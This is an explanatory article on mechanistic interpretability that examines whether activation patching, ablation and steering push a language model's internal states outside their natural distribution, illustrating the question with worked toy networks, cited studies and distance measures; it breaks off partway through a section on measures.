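# Validity of activation interventions: whether edited internal states stay within a model's natural distribution

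## Activation edits and the assumption that they produce realistic states

A language model predicts the next word of a text by passing it through a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation edit, or intervention, deliberately changes one or more of these vectors partway through the computation, and the remaining layers then run as usual. Researchers compare the resulting output with the model's output without the edit.

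Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, depends on activation edits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a structure in the activations as a feature for a concept only if it predicts the concept and has a causal effect on the associated behaviour, which researchers test with edits. These edits show how an altered model behaves, but researchers nearly always want to understand the unaltered one. To apply the results to the unaltered model, they usually assume that it could have reached the edited activation by itself.

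### One pair of sentences through the network

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient example. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses pairs such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Only the subject differs, and "senators" is plural in both, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the singular sentence wrong. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses the same task to compare languages, with prompts that differ only in the subject pronoun and the verb ending.

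Suppose that each word is one token, so that the sentence has positions 1 to 5. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, gives each token a starting vector, and every layer adds something to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and following the layout in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), the update at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is

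$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + A_{\ell,t} + M_{\ell,t}$$

Here $A_{\ell,t}$ is the output of attention, which reads the residual stream only at positions 1 to $t$. $M_{\ell,t}$ is the output of the MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at position 5 into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

The two runs initially differ only at position 2. Position 1 never differs, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Positions 3, 4 and 5 can differ once attention has carried information from the subject to them. The subject's number must reach position 5 by the end of the network, since the model picks the verb from that vector alone. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced this route in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, using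 longer sentences from the same benchmark. In early layers, the number is encoded at the subject noun. It moves to the last position mainly at layer 13, where attention head 7 has the largest effect. A few neurons in the MLPs of that layer and later layers turn it into a preference for a singular or plural verb.

### Four ways to edit an activation

Researchers run the model on the singular sentence (the base run) and on the plural sentence (the source run). They then edit the base run at one site, using values taken from the source run. A site is a layer and a position, and sometimes a single component, such as one attention head. The activations at that site are $h_b$ in the base run and $h_s$ in the source run, and the edited activation is $\tilde h$.

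Patching replaces an activation, or part of it, with the value from another input. A whole-vector patch is simply

$$\tilde h = h_s$$

If the model now prefers "are", the copied vector was enough to change the verb. A common measure $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a normalised version,

$$\rho = \frac{m(\text{patched}) - m(\text{base})}{m(\text{source}) - m(\text{base})}$$

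which is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it carries the output all the way to the source run's. Values below 0 or above 1 also occur, as Zhao notes, when the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation.

A subspace patch moves only part of the vector. For a single direction $u$ of length one,

$$\tilde h = h_b + (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_b)\,u$$

The component along $u$ now has the source run's value, and everything perpendicular to $u$ keeps the base run's.

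Ablation replaces the activation with something uninformative,

$$\tilde h = c$$

where $c$ may be a vector of zeros, an average over many inputs, or the value from an input picked at random. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists these as zero, mean and resample interventions and adds a noise version, in which the new value comes from a perturbed input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend patching between two matched prompts instead. Such a patch isolates one difference while holding the rest of the sentence fixed, and it tends to push the model less far from its ordinary operation.

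Steering adds a chosen vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$\tilde h = h_b + \alpha v$$

Ferrando and Costa-jussà edited head 7's output along its first principal component, the direction in which that output varies most across English sentences. They added this direction while the model read Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the predicted verb became plural. Subtracting it when the subjects were plural made the verb singular.

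These edits treat the same vector differently. In an invented example, an activation has two coordinates, one for the subject's number (−1 for singular, +1 for plural) and one for everything else at that position. The activation is (−1, 2) in the base run and (1, 5) in the source run.

| Edit | Edited activation | Did either run produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector patch | (1, 5) | Yes, the source run |
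| Subspace patch on the number coordinate | (1, 2) | No |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | No |
| Mean ablation, averaging the two runs | (0, 3.5) | No |
| Steering on the number coordinate, strength 4 | (3, 2) | No |

Some third sentence might well produce (1, 2). Whether one does is an empirical matter, and nothing in the formula settles it.

The subspace formula also does not specify which direction to use. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction, or a subspace of several dimensions. It freezes the model and trains a change of coordinates so that swapping a few of the new coordinates between runs produces the output that a hypothesised algorithm would give, such as "read the subject's number, then choose the matching verb".

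Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on fresh pairs after which the model gives the predicted output. If 90 of 100 swaps from plural into singular sentences yield "are", the IIA is 90 per cent.

Another source of directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many directions. Researchers can then ablate a direction by setting its coefficient to zero, or steer the model by adding more of that direction.

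### Why the edited state should be realistic

An activation edit passes an edited state $\tilde h$ to $f$, the part of the model after the edited site. The experiment shows how $f$ responds to $\tilde h$, but the researcher wants to know how $f$ responds to the states it receives in the unedited model. If $\tilde h$ is one of those states, the result is an example of how the model normally works. Otherwise, $f$ may work differently on $\tilde h$, because training shaped $f$ only on states that the training data produced.

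In the invented example, suppose a later neuron outputs $\max(0, x_1 - 2)$, where $x_1$ is the number coordinate, and raises the logit of "are" when active. The neuron outputs 0 in both sentences, where $x_1$ is −1 or +1. Steering $x_1$ to 3 activates it. The verb becomes plural, as the researcher expected, but some or all of the effect comes from a neuron that the model does not use for agreement.

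Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write that causal interventions assume the states they create are realistic for the model. They add that researchers often leave this assumption untested, although some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. They also measured departures from natural activations under three common methods. Researchers may leave causal assumptions in general unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, reviewed ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions needed for its evidence to identify a causal claim. Two human coders audited 30 papers and also found no such section.

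### Natural for which site, and on which inputs

Whether an edited activation is realistic depends on what it is compared with. Here the comparison is with the natural distribution, which is the distribution of activations that the unedited model produces at a given site on a stated set of inputs. Divergence is any departure of an edited activation from that distribution, however it is measured.

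Whether an activation is natural depends on both the layer and the set of inputs. A vector that is common at layer 2 may never occur at layer 13. The activation (1, 2) may be absent from every five-word sentence about authors and senators but occur regularly in newspaper text, so it can be outside the distribution for those sentences but within the distribution for English. A researcher who calls an edited state natural should therefore specify the set of inputs. Some tools require this set. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), estimates a separate distribution for each component from prompts and responses that the user supplies.

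Such a component-by-component estimate can show only marginal naturalness, meaning that the edited vector occurs naturally at its own site. Joint naturalness also requires that the vector occur together with that run's activations at other positions and layers.

The whole-vector patch is the only edit in the table that inserts a vector directly from a real run. That vector is natural at its own position and layer, but its combination with the rest of the state may not occur on any sentence. Copying position 2 from "The authors near the senators" into the run on "The author near the senators" before the first layer reproduces the source run exactly, because the sentences differ only at that position. If position 2 is instead copied at layer 13, the vector for "authors" sits beside vectors at positions 3 to 5 that have already had many layers to take in information from "author". If position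 5 is copied at layer 13, the last position carries a plural subject, while attention in later layers can still draw on the singular noun at position 2. Copying all five positions at once would remove the mismatch, because the run would be identical to the source run from that layer on, but the experiment would no longer show which position mattered.

Zhao urges caution in interpreting patches partly because a value from one run may be incompatible with the context of the other. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives an example in which states are patched between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. At layer 12, patching in the fine-tuned model's states from the positions after the text lowered the base model's score to −0.48, well below the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04. Because these states came from a model with different weights, they may not have been natural for the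 base model even individually, so the result cannot be attributed only to a mismatch between the patched states and the rest of the run.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads. Certain attention heads help a model complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When researchers ablate one of them, a later head that had not been doing the task takes over part of it. This backup head responds to a combination of activations that the ablation created.

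### Four kinds of claim

Researchers draw conclusions of very different reach from these experiments. Gemma 2B's handling of agreement can illustrate four of them.

- Control (this edit changes the output): "Adding the number direction to head 7's output at layer 13 makes the predicted verb plural."
- Localisation (this site carries the information): "In early layers, the residual stream at the subject noun carries the subject's number."
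- Variable (this subspace encodes some property): "The first principal component of head 7's output encodes subject number."
- Natural mechanism (the unedited model computes the answer this way): "On ordinary sentences, head 7 writes the subject's number along this direction, and later neurons read it to choose the verb."

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress most the difference between controlling a behaviour and identifying the variable behind it. A vector that reliably makes a model refuse requests gives control over refusal, but it may still blend several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well. They also object to treating a successful patch as the discovery of *the* mechanism, since other components might have produced the same change.

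When activations are copied between sentences to locate information, a site that shows no effect in one direction may still carry that information. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If the plural verb needs a plural signal from two components at once, copying the plural value into either one alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. If either signal suffices, each copy flips the verb. Copying singular values into the plural sentence reverses both results.

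The CausalGym results are a warning for variable claims, because the size of an edit's effect on the output depends partly on how hard the method searched for a large one. On Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, directions found by DAS had an average effect of 10.74 on a log-odds scale where 0 means no effect. Directions from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the property off the activations, reached 3.66. But DAS is also good at forcing arbitrary outputs unrelated to grammar. When Arora and colleagues adjusted for that, the probe scored higher, with 4.24 against 3.34 for DAS.

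*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) draws a similar distinction in testing whether models have causal access to a cue that swayed their decision. It requires a different control for each of three kinds of evidence: attributing the effect to a component, transporting a whole component between runs, and recovering the cue from the activations. In the main set of three models, every apparent success failed its control. One later result passed, but only on one measure in one model, and it is weakened because the interventions were unequal in size.

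Establishing the strongest of the four claims does not establish the others. Barez and colleagues point out that a validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for an edit. Researchers often do not specify which claim they are making. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. Their study was a pilot, and they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

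## Mathematical results on when edits leave the natural distribution and when it matters

Grant and colleagues measured how far common edits stray from natural activations and developed a theory of these departures, in a paper released in November 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They prove that, for most shapes of the set of natural activations, patching some of an activation's coordinates will sometimes produce a state outside that set. They also construct networks in which such states either do no harm or produce the expected output by an unnatural route. These networks are small enough to check by hand, and some of the paper's conclusions turn out to be weaker than stated.

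### Why recombined coordinates leave most sets

Suppose the natural activations at a site fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. A patch takes the first coordinate from the source run and keeps the second from the base run:

$$\tilde h = (h_{s,1},\ h_{b,2}), \qquad \|\tilde h\|^2 = h_{s,1}^2 + h_{b,2}^2$$

Both original points lie in the disc, so $h_{s,1}^2 + h_{s,2}^2 \le r^2$, and likewise for $h_b$. These conditions don't guarantee that the patched point satisfies $h_{s,1}^2 + h_{b,2}^2 \le r^2$. With $h_s = (r, 0)$ and $h_b = (0, r)$, the patched point is $(r, r)$, at a distance of $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre. Swapping source and base gives $(0, 0)$, the centre, so whether a patch leaves the disc can depend on which input is the source. If source and base are drawn independently and uniformly from the disc, only $1/2 - 4/\pi^2$ of patched points, or about 9.5 per cent, fall outside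 it.

The general result concerns patch-closed sets. A set is patch-closed if copying any selection of coordinates from one member into another always gives a member. Grant and colleagues prove that a nonempty set $\mathcal M$ in $d$ dimensions is patch-closed exactly when

$$\mathcal M = I_1 \times I_2 \times \dots \times I_d$$

where $I_i$, the projection of $\mathcal M$ onto coordinate $i$, contains every value that this coordinate takes in the set. In other words, every combination of individually possible values must be possible.

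Patching within such a product only exchanges allowed values, so the product is patch-closed. For the converse, let $t$ be any vector such that each $t_i$ is the $i$-th coordinate of some $h^{(i)} \in \mathcal M$. We start from $h^{(1)}$, copy in the second coordinate of $h^{(2)}$, then the third of $h^{(3)}$, and so on. Patch-closure keeps every resulting vector in $\mathcal M$, including the last, which is $t$.

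If $\mathcal M$ is also convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, each $I_i$ is an interval and $\mathcal M$ is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes are therefore not patch-closed. Non-convex sets can be patch-closed without being boxes, although the paper's main text names axis-parallel boxes as the only exceptions. One example is the grid $\{-1, 1\} \times \{0, 1, 2, 3, 4\}$, which the paper uses to build a synthetic dataset.

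The same condition had already appeared in work on image representations as factorised support. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, point out that it is weaker than statistical independence. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background are strongly correlated, but the support still factorises if a cow on sand is possible. They measure failures by the Hausdorff distance, which here is the largest distance from any recombined point to the nearest real one. For the disc it is $(\sqrt2 - 1)\,r$, the distance from a corner of the enclosing square to the disc's edge.

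### Finite samples and learned subspaces

The theorem is about the support, roughly the set of states with any chance of occurring, which is hard to apply to real activations. Two normally distributed coordinates with a correlation of 0.99 have the whole plane as their support, so no patch can leave it. Yet a patch that sets one coordinate 2 standard deviations above its mean and the other 2 below produces a state whose density is $e^{-400}$ times the density at the mean. But a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length can produce only finitely many activations at a site. Strictly speaking, these are its whole support, and almost any subspace patch produces a state outside it. To apply the theorem, a researcher has to decide how close a state must be to an observed activation to count as natural.

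Samples also cannot establish whether the set is a product. If a thousand activations have two coordinates each and no repeated values, their coordinates can be combined in a million ways, and the sample contains only a thousand of them. Every such sample fails the condition, whatever the underlying set, so a patched vector's absence from the sample is no evidence of divergence. Roth and colleagues concede that no dataset of realistic size could contain every combination of many factors, and they check only pairs. A run of natural-looking patches is also weak evidence that the set is a product. The disc is not a product, yet ten random patches between its points all stay inside it with a probability of about 37 per cent.

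The theorem covers every possible selection of coordinates, but DAS swaps one fixed block of learned coordinates. For DAS, the natural set only has to be the product of a set of values for that block and a set of values for the remaining coordinates. A change of coordinates can create this structure. For example, a square standing on its corner is not a product in the original axes but becomes one after a 45-degree rotation. No linear change of coordinates turns a disc into a product, because the result is always an ellipse. DAS is usually trained to produce the right output, and this training does nothing to favour coordinates in which the natural set is a product.

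If the learned coordinates were the model's separate variables, they might factorise anyway. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) proves that the dimensions of a disentangled representation, in which no dimension causes another, must have independent support, meaning that any value of one dimension can occur with any values of the others. The proof assumes that common causes never rule out a combination of values. A swap that leaves the natural set therefore means that the coordinates mix several variables or that the inputs exclude some combinations, but the swap alone cannot show which.

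### Changes that later layers ignore

A state outside the natural set may still be harmless if the later layers treat it like a natural one. For a weight matrix $W$, the null-space contains every vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, and adding such a vector to the input has no effect on the product. Grant and colleagues extend this to all the computation after the edited site. With $\psi$ for that computation and $X$ for a set of natural states, the behavioural null-space is

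$$\mathcal N(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \ \text{for all } x \in X \,\}$$

Despite the name, this is not generally a linear space. The neuron in the previous section that outputs $\max(0, x_1 - 2)$ gives 0 for both natural values of the number coordinate, −1 and +1. Adding 1 to the coordinate leaves both outputs at 0, but adding 2 raises the plural value to 3 and activates the neuron. An edit that is harmless at one strength may therefore be harmful when doubled.

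Divergence inside the behavioural null-space cannot mislead anyone about what $\psi$ as a whole does with the state, because the output is the same with or without it. Claims about the parts of $\psi$ are less safe. In their conference talk, Grant and colleagues use the example

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - 1 \\ 2 - 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

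All four products of a weight and an input are nonzero, and they cancel only when summed. A researcher who recorded only the first input's contributions would see 1 and 2, even though the vector has no effect on the result. The talk also distinguishes between claiming to have found *a* pathway that performs some computation and claiming to have found *the* pathway. An edit that works by an unnatural route can support the first claim and still mislead about the second.

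An edit can also be harmless when it breaks a natural correlation between variables. Suppose a variable $b$ is about 5 whenever another variable $a$ is high and about 1 whenever $a$ is low, and later layers respond only to the sign of $b$. Patching $b = 1$ into a run where $a$ is high creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but $b$ stays positive, so the output doesn't change. The unnatural pair doesn't undermine the claim that the model reads $b$ along the patched direction, though it would undermine a claim about how $a$ and $b$ normally vary together. Grant and colleagues insist that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made, and argue that no fixed list of harmless divergences could serve every claim.

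### A unit that fires only after the edit

A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active, and influences the output, after an edit. Grant and colleagues demonstrate one with a network that takes four inputs, passes them to three units, and adds up what the units produce:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75\,h_1 + 0.25\,h_2 + 0.5\,h_4 - 0.5)$$

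$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$

$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

$$s = u_1 + u_2 + u_3$$

The numbers multiplying the inputs make up a weight matrix with three rows, one per unit, and four columns, one per input.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. A positive score $s$ means class A, and there are two natural states in each class. Averaging them gives $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]$ for class A and $[0, 0, 1, 0.5]$ for class B. The difference of the means is

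$$\delta = [0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5]$$

Adding $\delta$ to a class-B state is ordinary steering at strength 1, which should turn the state into class A.

| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + δ | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
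| B2 + δ | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds on both states, and the resulting scores match those of natural class-A states. But for B1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which none of the four natural states activates. The unit's input before the ReLU is $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$, and the last term is positive only because the edit moved the fourth coordinate to −0.5, below any natural value. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that $\delta$ works through the network's usual test for class A.

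For B2, no new unit fires. The active unit is unit 1, which responds to A1, and its activation is the same as in A1, so checking which units are on would show nothing unusual. The route is still not quite natural, because the first two coordinates only bring unit 1 to its threshold ($0.375 + 0.125 - 0.5 = 0$). The entire activation of 0.25 comes from the fourth coordinate, which is 0 in both class-A states but here keeps part of its class-B value. The paper's conclusion that the patch crosses the boundary only through an unnatural circuit holds only for B1.

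### The convex-hull check

Grant and colleagues test whether divergence caused the change of class by moving the edited state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A's natural states, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The network no longer assigns the projected state to class A, which they take as confirmation that divergence was the cause.

The hull of A1 and A2 is the line segment of points $[t,\ 1 - t,\ 1,\ 0]$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. On this segment, unit 3 is always 0, unit 1 gives $0.5t - 0.25$ when $t$ is above 0.5, and unit 2 gives $0.5 - t$ when $t$ is below 0.5. The score is therefore positive everywhere except at the midpoint $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]$, where it is 0. This midpoint is the class-A mean, and both edited states project onto it.

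The projection therefore replaces each edited state with one that the network does not classify as A. That state would fail to score as A even if the divergence had been irrelevant. The check also removes the effect for B2, where no hidden unit was involved, so it does not distinguish the two cases. Holding unit 3 at its natural value of 0 does distinguish them, because the score then falls to 0 for B1 + δ but stays at 0.25 for B2 + δ.

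The problem with hulls also arises in other networks, because averages of natural states can be unnatural whenever those states lie on a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives an example from language models answering questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line from one answer's activation towards another's passed through the space inside the curve on which the answers lie. Probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

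Natural states can also fall outside the convex hull of the available sample. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never lies inside the convex hull of the existing ones. Their argument is about datasets in general, not activations specifically, but residual streams usually have many hundreds of dimensions. Testing whether an activation lies inside the hull could therefore reject most new natural activations along with the edited ones.

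### Effects that appear only in other contexts

Some edits look right in every context a researcher tests but go wrong in others. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, defined formally as a perturbation that belongs to the behavioural null-space for a limited set of contexts but not for the full set.

Their illustration adds an output layer to the ReLU network. With $c$ standing for a number supplied by the context, the scores for three classes are

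$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5\,u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1$$

The network predicts the letter with the highest score and breaks ties in favor of the earlier letter. For the edited state B1 + δ, where only $u_3$ is active, with value 0.5, $y_A$ is 0.25 and $y_C$ is $c - 0.5$. The network predicts A when $c \le 0.75$ and C when $c > 0.75$.

The paper gives 1 as the context value below which the network would not naturally predict C. The correct thresholds are higher, because at $c = 1$ a natural state has $y_C = 0$, which is less than $y_B = 0.25$.

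| State | Highest score other than C | Score for C | Predicts C when c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.25 | c − 1 | 1.25 |
| A2 | 0.5 | c − 1 | 1.5 |
| B1, B2 | 0.25 | c − 1 | 1.25 |
| B1 + δ | 0.25 | c − 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B2 + δ | 0.25 | c − 1 | 1.25 |

Between 0.75 and 1.25, only the edited B1 among these states produces class C. This range is twice as wide as the paper's figures imply, which if anything strengthens the example.

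Under the formal definition, adding $\delta$ to B1 is not null in the tested contexts, because it turns B into A, as intended. The dormant part appears when the edited state is compared with a natural class-A state such as A1. Their predictions agree up to $c = 0.75$ and then diverge.

That agreement covers only the winning class. The edited state's score for C is 0.5 higher than A1's in every context, so a researcher who compared all the scores would have noticed the problem without finding a context where the prediction is wrong. In a larger network, this comparison could miss the problem, because the difference might reach the outputs only in contexts that activate a later unit. Grant and colleagues accept that testing all contexts is infeasible. They recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and testing whether an edit's effect varies with context.

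### Cancelling weights

A misleading patch does not require a dormant unit, or any nonlinearity. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

and the sign of $y$ decides the class. On natural inputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary but are always equal, so they cancel, and the decision depends only on the mean of $h_3$ and $h_4$. Take a base state $[1, 1, 1, 1]$, with $y = 1$, and a source state $[3, 3, -1, -1]$, with $y = -1$. Patching only the second coordinate gives $[1, 3, 1, 1]$ and

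$$y = 1 - 3 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = -1$$

The patch reproduces the source run's output exactly and scores 1 on the normalised measure of patching effects. By that measure, $h_2$ determines the output, although it has no net influence in the unedited network. Every coordinate of the edited state is within its natural range, but the mismatch between $h_1$ and $h_2$ never occurs naturally. In the theorem's terms, the natural set is not a product because it requires $h_1 = h_2$. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is a dormant direction, meaning that it is constant across natural inputs but changing it can change the output.

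Further patches would expose the error. Copying $h_1$ alone gives $y = 3$, which moves the decision in the wrong direction. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together leaves $y$ at 1. Copying $h_3$ and $h_4$ gives −1, this time by the mechanism the network uses.

Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. It would require either that two rows of the preceding weight matrix be multiples of each other, or that the inputs vary in only a few dimensions and the rows partially match.

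The example also limits what a related result can guarantee. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study how much the effect of patching a component depends on the state of everything else. They call this dependence the interaction, INT. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two runs, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the later computation. If $\Psi$ is smooth enough to have second derivatives, they show that

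$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\, \|\delta_B\|\, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

The last factor measures the maximum curvature of $\Psi$ over the region between the runs. Closely matched prompts keep the first two factors small. If $\Psi$ is affine there (linear plus a constant), the interaction is zero however different the two runs are. The bound is a reason to worry less about mismatched contexts where later layers are nearly affine.

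In the cancelling-weights example, $y$ is linear, so the interaction is exactly zero. Raising $h_2$ from 1 to 3 lowers $y$ by 2 in both the base run's context and the source run's. The patch has the same effect in every context but is still misleading about the mechanism. A small interaction shows that the measured effect does not depend on the mismatch with the rest of the run, but not whether the component varies independently on natural inputs.

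### An algorithm for sorting harmless from harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues turn the behavioural null-space into a practical test. Given an edited state that should belong to class K, the steps are:

1. Find its $n$ nearest neighbours among the natural states of class K.
2. Fit a flat surface of $r$ dimensions through these neighbours, using their first $r$ principal components.
3. Project the edited state onto this surface, and let $v$ be the difference between the edited state and its projection.
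4. Add $v$ to each state in an evaluation set of natural activations, run the remaining computation $\psi$, and record how much the output changes.
5. Call the divergence harmless if the largest change is no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, and harmful otherwise.

The test uses the projection only to isolate the unnatural part of the edit, $v$, and then adds $v$ to states known to be natural. Unlike the hull check, it does not depend on the projected point's own class. In the cancelling-weights example, with neighbours that span the natural set, $v$ is $[-1, 1, 0, 0]$. Adding it changes $y$ by −2 on every input, and the algorithm correctly reports harm.

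The ReLU network is harder. Fitting a line through A1 and A2 and using all four natural states for evaluation gives the following results.

| Edited state | v | Largest change in the score s | Does any natural state change class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 + δ (unit 3 fires) | [0, 0, 0, −0.5] | 0.5 | No |
| B2 + δ (no new unit fires) | [0, 0, 0, 0.5] | 0.25 | Yes, B2 becomes A |

With $\psi$ as the score and a tolerance below 0.25, both edits count as harmful. With a tolerance between 0.25 and 0.5, only the edit that activates the hidden unit does. With $\psi$ as the predicted class, the algorithm classifies B1 + δ as harmless and B2 + δ as harmful, which is the opposite of what someone looking for hidden units would want. The result therefore depends on the choice of output and tolerance, and the algorithm doesn't specify either.

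Grant and colleagues offer the procedure only for settings where a researcher will treat everything inside the null-space as harmless and everything outside it as harmful. They describe it as an approximation without guarantees, especially where dormant behavioural changes are possible, because an evaluation set that lacks the critical context cannot reveal them. They also say they have no principled way to classify divergence as harmful for an arbitrary claim. Their remedy, a training penalty called the counterfactual latent loss, reduces all kinds of divergence, but they warn that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

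The *reward-lens* library uses a simpler rule. It flags a patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance, a distance from the mean scaled by the natural spread in each direction, exceeds 2. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. The rule never tests the unnatural part of the edit separately, so it gives the same label to an off-distribution patch that works for the right reason and one that works through a hidden unit. The threshold is also very strict as written, since a typical natural state has a distance of about 28 for normally distributed activations with 768 dimensions.

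Liu and Chen published an independent evaluation of the null-space algorithm, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, in September 2026. They added hidden pathways to networks, then switched them off to see which successful edits depended on them. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful edit that depended on a hidden pathway above a randomly chosen one that did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

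In a small synthetic network, the algorithm reached an AUROC of 0.87. At a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the harmful edits, it wrongly flagged only 4 per cent of the harmless null-space ones. Results were much less consistent in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, where its average AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 depending on the model, the task and the type of pathway. It did worst on pathways where every neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination of values was unusual, scoring below chance in six of eight pairings of model and task. Liu and Chen caution that planted pathways can be used to test what a detector can find, but not to estimate how often trained models contain such pathways.

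## Measuring an edited state's distance from natural activations

The null-space algorithm and the convex-hull check both need a set of natural activations and some measure of how far an edited state lies from it. Researchers use many measures, which can rank the same two edits in opposite orders. Here, $h_b$ is the base run's activation, $\tilde h$ is the edited one, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are a sample of natural activations from the same site.

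### Measures for a single state

The two simplest measures compare the edited activation with the one it replaced:

$$\text{norm ratio} = \frac{\|\tilde h\|}{\|h_b\|}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\tilde h \cdot h_b}{\|\tilde h\|\,\|h_b\|}$$

The norm ratio stays at 1 under any pure rotation, and the cosine stays at 1 under any pure rescaling. Both compare the edited state with only one natural activation, $h_b$, so they don't show how unusual a change is for that site. A norm ratio of 1.5 may be ordinary at a site where norms vary widely and extreme at one where they hardly vary. The length of the edit also means little without a natural comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports function vectors (vectors meant to make a model perform a task) with norms of 210.80 and 20.22 in two models, compared with median natural changes of 2.74 and 0.78.

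The nearest-neighbour distance brings in the natural sample:

$$d_{\text{NN}} = \min_i \|\tilde h - x_i\|$$

Measuring the distance from an edited state to the nearest natural activation in a sample requires no assumptions about the shape of the natural set. But this distance shrinks as the sample grows, and it weights every direction equally, including those in which natural states barely vary. Its average over many edits can also mislead, because an edit that turned every state into the same natural activation would score zero. Grant and colleagues include a version that avoids this by pairing each natural activation with only one edited state.

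The Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by its natural spread. With $\mu$ for the mean of the natural activations and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix,

$$D = \sqrt{(\tilde h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\tilde h - \mu)}$$

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, $D$ measures how many standard deviations the state is from the mean in each coordinate and combines these numbers by Pythagoras's theorem. This treats the natural set as one solid ellipsoid, so when the natural states form a ring, the empty centre has a distance of 0.

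Two further measures handle curved sets by fitting them piece by piece. The local PCA residual fits a flat surface, as the null-space algorithm does, but around each natural state $x_i$ and with enough principal components to explain 95 per cent of the local variance. With $P_i$ for the projection onto that surface's directions,

$$d_{\text{PCA}} = \min_i \|(I - P_i)(\tilde h - x_i)\|$$

Only movement off the surface counts. A state that has moved a very long way along it scores zero.

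The local linear reconstruction error is the distance that remains after approximating $\tilde h$ by a weighted sum of its $k$ nearest neighbours:

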